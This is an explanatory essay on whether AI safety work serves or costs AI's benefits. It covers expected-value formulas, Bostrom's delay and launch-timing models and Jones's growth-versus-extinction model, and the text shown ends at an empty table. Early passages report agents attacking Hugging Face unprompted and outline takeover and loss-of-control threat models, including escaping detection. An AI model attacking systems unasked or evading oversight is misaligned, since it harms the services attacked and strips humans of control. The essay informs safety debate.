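# AI Risk Reduction and AI's Benefits: Whether Safety Serves or Costs Progress, and Whether Rivals Can Cooperate on It

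## What it means for safety to serve AI's benefits or to compete with them

AI risk reduction, or safety work, is anything people do to make a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less likely or less harmful. It covers technical research, testing, safeguards against misuse, legal rules and slower development. In this debate, "catastrophe" usually means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

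On the instrumental view, safety work is valuable mainly because it makes AI's benefits attainable. A cure for cancer, for example, is useless if humanity has died out. A trade-off exists when people can get more safety only by giving up some benefit, such as earlier access to a medicine, money, or a more useful product. Both ideas can apply to the same safety work, since six months of extra testing can raise the chance that anyone benefits from a powerful AI system and also delay those benefits by six months.

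### Benefits and risks

Doctors, scientists and teachers already use general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People hope for larger benefits from future systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that it could reduce poverty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could develop therapies that reverse aging.

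The gravest risk is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems weren't capable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. By September Amodei was more worried. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He wrote that a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

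Misuse comes from the same abilities that make AI useful, since a system that writes working software can also help write malware. In 2025 several developers released models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Economic disruption is the least certain of the three dangers. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Much misuse and disruption would fall short of catastrophe but reduce AI's benefits.

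### Expected value

A short formula puts the two ideas together. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe and *B* the benefit if people avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, then

expected value = (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose AI's benefits, *B*, are worth 100 and the chance of losing them, *p*, is 10%. Their expected value is 90. A safety measure that halves *p* to 5% but reduces *B* by 2%, perhaps through delay, raises the expected value to 0.95 × 98, or 93.1. A measure that halves *p* but reduces *B* by 8% lowers the expected value from 90 to 0.95 × 92, or 87.4. Both measures make the benefits more likely but smaller, and only the first is worth adopting.

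The measure here breaks even if it gives up about 5.3% of *B*. In general, a measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *q* breaks even when it gives up a fraction (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) of the benefit. Halving a 2% risk is therefore worth giving up about 1% of *B*, while halving a 50% risk is worth giving up a third. As *p* approaches certainty, halving it becomes worth giving up nearly all of *B*. Much of the disagreement over how far to slow AI down comes from different estimates of *p*.

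The sums also depend on where zero lies. If zero stands for life as it is now, without advanced AI, then extinction is a loss and needs a negative value. Writing *L* for the size of that loss, the expected value becomes (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*. With *L* equal to 100, the costlier measure pays for itself:

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit if avoided | Expected value, catastrophe = 0 | Expected value, catastrophe = −100 |
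|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Measure costing 2% of *B* | 5% | 98 | 93.1 | 88.1 |
| Measure costing 8% of *B* | 5% | 92 | 87.4 | 82.4 |

The break-even cost doubles, to about 10.5%. Futures full of suffering, which some philosophers think worse than extinction, would push it higher still.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) applies the same product to the whole future of humanity, multiplying the chance of surviving this century by the value of the future if humanity does survive. His example is an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk then adds 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible adds 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. On these figures, a measure that ended all risk of catastrophe but lowered the quality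 of the future from 10% to 8%, for example by leaving power in a few hands, would just break even. A safety measure can therefore do harm by making the future worse as well as by delaying it.

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Daniel Castro objects in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that such figures have no empirical basis. There is no historical record to count from, and extinction would require a long chain of events: AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain access to resources, escape detection and overcome any remaining barriers. Researchers have demonstrated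 only pieces of this chain, in controlled settings. The objection is fair against precise estimates, but the lack of a record isn't evidence that *p* is small. This uncertainty does favor measures with few downsides, because they pass the test at almost any *p*.

The effect of a measure on *p* is just as hard to estimate. The economist Li Gan, who models AI development under safety rules, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and treats that quantity as the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The halving in the example above is likewise an assumption. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

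### When safety is free

Developers can sometimes make an AI system safer without making it less useful, because its current design leaves room to improve both. For example, a chatbot filter that blocks every question containing the word "virus" turns away nursing students, while a determined attacker can rephrase the question and get through. A filter that examines the whole request could stop more attackers and fewer students. Once the developer has made all the improvements of this kind, a stricter filter catches more attackers only by refusing more students. Economists call a choice efficient when no alternative would improve one goal without hurting another, and a trade-off in the strict sense exists only among efficient choices.

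How soon a developer reaches that point depends partly on engineering, but better engineering cannot remove every conflict. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice and has fewer limits on its computing power or information than the other two. They prove that helping the defender through public advice involves a fundamental trade-off. For instance, a public explanation of a software flaw helps the owner repair it but also helps an intruder exploit it. The researchers also examine advice that only the defender can use, which the result does not rule out.

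Computing power is another limit. In Gan's model, a developer divides it among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. In his scenario the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, so raising the safety share to 25% would take 20 percentage points from the other two. This assumes that the developer has no idle chips and that capability research does nothing for safety. Castro disputes the second assumption because more capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities and studying how models work internally. If so, progress can widen the available choices, but it may also increase the danger, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

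Safety can even raise *B*. Bengio and colleagues argue that accidents and misuse erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, so preventing them would help realize the technology's potential. The opposing consideration is the alignment tax, which is the lower performance, higher cost or lower speed that a developer accepts to make a model safer.

### Whose benefit

The value of *B* depends on whose benefits are counted. Suppose only one company adopts the measure that reduces AI's benefits to the world by 2%. The delay may be short, but the company could lose 30% of its own expected gain if customers leave for a rival in the meantime. Its expected value would then fall from 90 to 66.5 (0.95 × 70), even though the world's would rise to 93.1. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

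Such losses weigh most on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The losses give each company a motive to race, developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. A safety measure can be incompatible with racing for a single company even when its benefits to everyone together far outweigh its drawbacks.

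Governments face a similar problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, concedes in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that AI capabilities bring real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. A state might gladly accept a limit that its rivals also kept, but it would want verification, meaning outside checks that a party keeps its promises about how it develops AI.

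The answer also depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view considers only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also includes everyone who might come to exist. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. In his timing model, he weighs the lives lost to delay against the gain in safety. Other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. On an impersonal view, far larger sacrifices for safety can be worthwhile, because extinction would eliminate a very long future, while delay would use up only a small part of it.

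### Hazard over time

A single *p* does not show when the danger arises. Researchers describe that with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 89%, which leaves about an 11% chance of catastrophe. This is slightly below the 12% you would get by adding up the monthly rates, because each later month's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

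Gan, following Bostrom, distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, because the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to do harm. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

Spreading the same AI advances over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. A complete pause stops new steps while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. Extra time therefore lowers the total risk only if safety work makes enough use of it. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

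### Positions

Amodei takes a middle position. He argues that AI's risk is not fixed and that careful developers can make it very small. He favors pacing development and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the risk near certainty. Their 2025 book, quoted in The Decoder, states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for a worldwide ban. But they do not reject AI's benefits altogether. MIRI's draft treaty permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, and Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Accelerationists want faster development. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The reviewer in Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the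 lives AI could end. Others deny that safety and AI's benefits conflict, but they favor different policies. Castro wants more testing, monitoring and security without a slowdown. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Daniel Privitera argued in Time in 2023 that the world can have progress, safety and democratic participation together, but they also wanted governments to track AI chips in case it became necessary to slow or pause some kinds of development.

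## The cost of delay for future generations and for people alive today

Nick Bostrom has written two papers about delaying advanced technology, and their conclusions differ but are compatible because he counts different people in each. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous delay. In 2026 he counted only people who already exist, and argued that they would often do better to accept a large risk than to wait more than a few years for a smaller one.

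### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the case for speed, which is that stars are burning energy an advanced civilization could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's higher estimate assumes simulated minds. Computers around a single star might perform 10⁴² operations per second and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁷, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

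Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because any delay is tiny beside the time that extinction would cancel. Suppose people could use the stars for a billion years and every year is worth the same. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Bostrom puts the figure at more than 10 million years because galaxies last for billions. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so even a slight reduction in the risk would outweigh it.

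Bostrom sums up the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!" He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He uses "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but many writers use it to mean the value lost through extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

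### Possible people, good lives and reducible risk

The argument assumes that people who may never exist count morally. On a person-affecting view, a life that never begins is no loss to anyone. Bostrom adds in a footnote that almost any large decision changes which children people conceive, so a different decision would usually have produced different people rather than made the same people better off.

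Even if possible people count for much less than existing people, the future still outweighs the present. A population of 10²³ over a billion years adds up to 10³² years of life. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each, the lifespan Bostrom assumes in his later paper, add up to about 10¹³. The first total would remain larger if each of its years counted for a billionth of a billionth of an existing person's year. Some readers distrust the method for this reason. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's 2026 paper objects that speculation about the next million years should not make everyone now alive count for almost nothing.

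The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption in 2003, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilization that had settled a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. As long as the future would be good, how good it would be does not affect the choice between speed and safety. If it were only a tenth as good, a year of delay and a percentage point of risk would each lose a tenth as much value, so a percentage point of risk would still be as bad as 10 million years of delay. But the argument fails if the future would be bad. Another forum commenter thinks that many attempts at alignment that narrowly fail would end in something worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people had AI that obeyed only them and kept everyone else in servitude forever. If such outcomes are likely, safety work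 has to prevent them as well as extinction.

Finally, safety work has to lower the risk before something else destroys humanity. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could come first. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs these dangers against the danger of superintelligence. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, *P* the chance that launching superintelligence would destroy it, and *k* the rate at which safety work lowers *P*. Waiting one more year raises the chance that a launch succeeds by about *k* × *P*. It also costs *h* × (1 − *P*), because humanity may be gone before a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when

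*P* = *h* / (*h* + *k*).

If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year (*h*) and safety work cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% a year (*k*), delay is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 39 years, and the other dangers have roughly a 4% chance of destroying humanity in that time. A small cut in risk may in principle be worth millions of years of delay, but with steady progress on safety, the remaining risk would be too small after a few decades to justify waiting longer.

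### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the calculation changes for a person-affecting utilitarian, who counts only existing people. If none of these people could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life. He considered that a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If life extension might arrive in time, however, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper calculates this tradeoff.

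Bostrom compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a slowly growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or add many years of better health. A more skillful surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die while waiting. Several writers have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because anyone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed.

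Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version, argues that Bostrom leaves out the patient's wishes, as though a planner were to set the date of the operation. Bostrom answers that the patient would still decide, and that analyzing the choice is useful whoever ought to make it. Other commenters point out a more serious weakness in the analogy. Failed heart surgery kills one person, who agreed to the operation, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone, including people who had refused, and there would be no later generations.

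Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

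(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, perhaps because aging proved hard to treat, the threshold would be one third.

The general formula also allows for life becoming better. Let *m₀* be the yearly chance of death now and *m₁* the yearly chance after a successful launch, and let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

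*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) / (*q₁* × *m₀*).

If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the long-lived case and from one third to two thirds in the 60-year case.

These figures assume that everyone gets the treatment. A forum commenter doubts this because rich people or countries might keep the new medicine to themselves. If the treatment reached one person in ten and the rest still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to about 77%.

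Another critic compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a lottery that kills a random 97% of humanity and gives the other 3% their 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, and most people would find the lottery monstrous. Yet the gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because the lottery leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replies that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only that proceeding raises life expectancy at any risk below that level, in a model that ignores distribution and the falling value of additional years. He adds that killing people may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even when the expected results match. He describes his original claim fairly, but he also concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable.

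### When waiting stops paying

A real decision-maker can also wait while the risk falls. The following stopping rule simplifies Bostrom's timing model. It assumes a single launch date, a constant yearly chance of death *m₀* before launch, a life expectancy of *L* years after a successful launch, and a catastrophe risk *p* that falls at a steady rate *k*. It counts every year of life equally.

Consider waiting one more year. Safety work lowers the risk by *k* × *p*, which is worth *k* × *p* × *L* years of life, and people enjoy one more ordinary year. Against that, each person has a chance *m₀* of dying before the launch and so losing an expected (1 − *p*) × *L* years. The gain and the loss are equal when

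*k* × *p* × *L* + 1 = *m₀* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

*p* = (*m₀* − 1/*L*) / (*k* + *m₀*).

This example assumes an annual death rate of 2.5% before launch (*m₀*), a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch (*L*), and a launch risk that falls at a rate of 10% a year (*k*). When the risk is 50%, waiting another year adds about 71 years of life expectancy and takes away 17.5. When the risk is 10%, waiting adds 15 years and takes away 31.5. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, which takes about 9.5 years to reach from 50%. A person who faced a risk of 90% would do better to launch at once than never to launch, and better still to wait about 15 years. The 97% threshold, below which launching at once is better than never launching, is therefore little guide to what to do when the risk is falling.

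Some commenters complain that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. Bostrom agrees that it is somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it as an illustration. The figure barely affects the stopping rule. Even with endless life, the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. Assuming a small gain in lifespan changes the result more. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, they should wait until the risk falls to 6.7%, which would take about 20 years.

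This rule is nearly the same as Binder's, except that Binder uses the chance that humanity dies out in a given year and Bostrom uses the chance that a person dies in a given year. The next table applies both rules to different losses, always with a starting risk of 50% that falls at 10% a year. The first row uses the billion-year future described above and ignores every other danger.

| What waiting puts at risk | Loss per year of waiting | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait |
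|---|---|---|---|
| Unused stars only | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 177 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| One country's survival, if it fears a devastating war | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| The lives of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |

Governments or individuals who think mainly of their own survival would therefore launch sooner than is best for humanity as a whole.

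Bostrom's own results, which compound safety progress once a year, cover a wide range of cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
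| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published figure for a 95% risk falling at 1% a year is 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that this was a misprint for about 31.4.)

When the starting risk is high, the longest waits are best if safety research lowers that risk slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it does not fall at all, waiting achieves nothing, and launching at once beats never launching in every column because even a 95% risk is below the 97% threshold. The results therefore depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which Bostrom treats as an assumption.

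### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst-off

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year, but many people care less about what is far away. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting therefore removes most of the case for a desperate gamble, because most of the gain would come in later centuries.

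Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people more impatient to launch. Once the improvement is very large, increasing it further hardly matters, and the main consideration is the chance of living to experience it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting future years becomes a reason to launch sooner, because delay would postpone the better years.

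Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking that bet. The table adds these changes one after another.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
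|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | At once | 14.3 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once | 27.1 years |
| Also, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom finds that such adjustments do not overturn his basic result. This is true where safety work makes good progress (second column). With slow progress, the best launch date moves from now to 29 years away and back again, depending on how much people value the distant future and how good they expect it to be. The risks that remain at launch are also high. With all the adjustments, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is still about 21% on the best launch date.

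An average also hides disagreement between people. Under the simplified rule, at a risk of 50%, someone with ten years left to live would launch almost at once, while someone with sixty years left would wait 13 years. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this view favors an earlier launch, because the poor and the sick have less to lose and the old and the sick are less able to wait.

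Bostrom considers one view that favors a much later launch of superintelligence. On this "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. A successful launch would then be worth less for lengthening lives, though improving them would still count. A risky launch would threaten the young far more than the old, who have already had a full life, so priority would go to the young, who do better to wait. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue late years because those years now bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people place a high value on the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

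### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These models assume a steady rate of progress, which is unrealistic. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can run it under restrictions, look for failures, and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

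In his multiphase model, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, depending on the scenario, and 2% after that. A pause of 1.3 years appears so often in his results because the first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, while the next five, at the 5% rate, remove less than a quarter of what is left. In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause after the system arrives is then 9 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 5 years if it is 95%.

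Bostrom also considers whether people should develop the system sooner if they could. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. People would launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but five years sooner. At a starting risk of 80%, it is better not to hurry. Bostrom summarizes the general lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should approach the capability quickly and then take time before deploying it widely.

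He also prefers a late, short pause for other reasons. Nearly superintelligent systems may make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and a long pause would prolong that danger. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. One that lasts too long might become a permanent ban.

The advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed the size of that burst rather than measuring it. If researchers can learn nearly as much from weaker systems, there is less to gain from hurrying. A pause also requires someone able to stop, and one commenter compares the strategy to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on safety work, but notes that any lead is now only a few months, which is shorter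 than most of his pauses.

Tests can let people decide when to launch based on evidence instead of pausing for a fixed time. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when the system arrives is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. People can then launch early after several passes and hold back after failures.

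In the scenario with five years to go, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people no longer hold back systems that seem safe. Bostrom's tests can expose a terrible system but can seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also don't help if decision-makers intend to launch regardless of the result.

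Medicine could change the timing more than tests do. If doctors learned to slow aging without superintelligence, people could wait longer for it. With yearly mortality at a tenth of its present level, the wait under the simplified rule would end when the risk fell to 1.7% instead of 19%, which would take about 34 years from a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer delay. A forum critic faults him for never estimating how likely it is, even though he varies the rate of safety progress in detail. He answers that longevity research has advanced slowly, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. His answer still leaves a gap in the argument for speed, because anyone who expects good anti-aging medicine within a few decades should use a lower mortality rate from the start.

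### Children, strangers and the human future

The largest objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that a philosopher known for defending them published a case for speed that ignores them. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy, and that he has put off the impersonal analysis, which would count future generations, and may never complete it. Häggström calls these caveats a way to deny responsibility for a reckless recommendation, and holds that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish first.

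Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that the conclusion presents surgery as the right analogy without adding "if only existing people count". The criticism is justified, because a reader who knows the slogan and the analogy but not the assumptions would come away with advice that Bostrom does not give. Bostrom told the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex ethics and thinks it useful to find out what it implies.

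Even people who think only of their own generation want more than long and pleasant lives. Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replies that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for parents and grandparents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He also suggests that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it. He has no similar answer about the end of the world, which he says belongs with the impersonal analysis he set aside. But if existing people want humanity to continue, extinction would thwart that desire, so there is reason for caution even on a person-affecting view, and his models omit it.

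How much people care about humanity's future is uncertain. Häggström guesses that the average person, if offered a life of 1,000 years at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, would think the question mad. A forum commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The commenter also says that people have fewer children than ever and that politics is mostly about the living.

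Habryka tests the narrow view on earlier generations. Suppose a medieval kingdom had a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing all humanity. Drinking it would have raised life expectancy from 40 years to 70, but if every generation had taken such bets, humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily to the end. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet on the narrow view nobody would be worse off.

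Bostrom replies that governments come closer to serving present citizens than to weighing all possible people equally. They spend far more on current comforts than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts behind. Habryka accepts that governments give future people less weight, but thinks this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. His argument is stronger on this point, because Bostrom's figures depend on giving future people no weight at all.

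Modest concern for future generations considerably changes the best time to launch AI. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting 8 months. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The wait can be so much longer because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak. In every case that Bostrom had tabulated, the same sacrifice postponed the launch by at least four years. However, the sacrifice would achieve nothing in the cases where safety work makes no progress.

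Consent is a separate issue from timing. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but nobody can accept one on behalf of strangers simply because it would raise their life expectancy. Häggström notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks excessive, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

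## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Bostrom's model measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life, while economists usually start from income. They imagine a planner who wants to maximize total welfare and must decide how much AI-driven growth to accept when each year of it brings some risk of extinction. The answer depends largely on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

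### Jones's planner

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, begins with a simple case in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by a share *g* and has a chance *r* of killing everyone. A planner chooses only how many years to use it. The model treats all the growth and risk from those years as arriving at once. If humanity survives, people consume at the new level forever.

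One more year of AI raises all later consumption by *g*, but puts a share *r* of all later life at risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner carries on as long as *r* × *v* is less than *g*, and stops when

*v* = *g* / *r*.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption, so *v* starts at about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, using it at all is worthwhile only if the yearly extinction risk is below about 1.7%.

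As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, the economist's measure of well-being. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

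Suppose growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, so the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If consumption *c* is set to 1 today, logarithmic utility gives *v* = 6 + ln *c*, so ln *c* must reach 4, which means consumption must rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility instead has a curvature of 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

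| Curvature | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of AI use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

Under logarithmic utility, a yearly risk of 2% makes *g* / *r* equal to 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never starts using AI. At the lower risk figure, the planner uses it for 40 years. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and thinks the real uncertainty surely includes both.

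The large gamble also gains less than it seems to. Under logarithmic utility, a 55-fold increase in consumption raises well-being from 6 to 10 if humanity survives. With a 67% chance of survival, expected well-being is only 6.7, so the gamble is worth about as much as a risk-free 12% increase in well-being.

Most estimates of how people behave toward risk imply a curvature above 1. Jones also finds the consequences of logarithmic utility unappealing, since infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction. Both points favor the cautious rows of the table, at least for people in rich countries. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8%. But the same curve implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less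 than a seventh of the US average, about $5,700 a year, which is hard to believe of the many people who live on less.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

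| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
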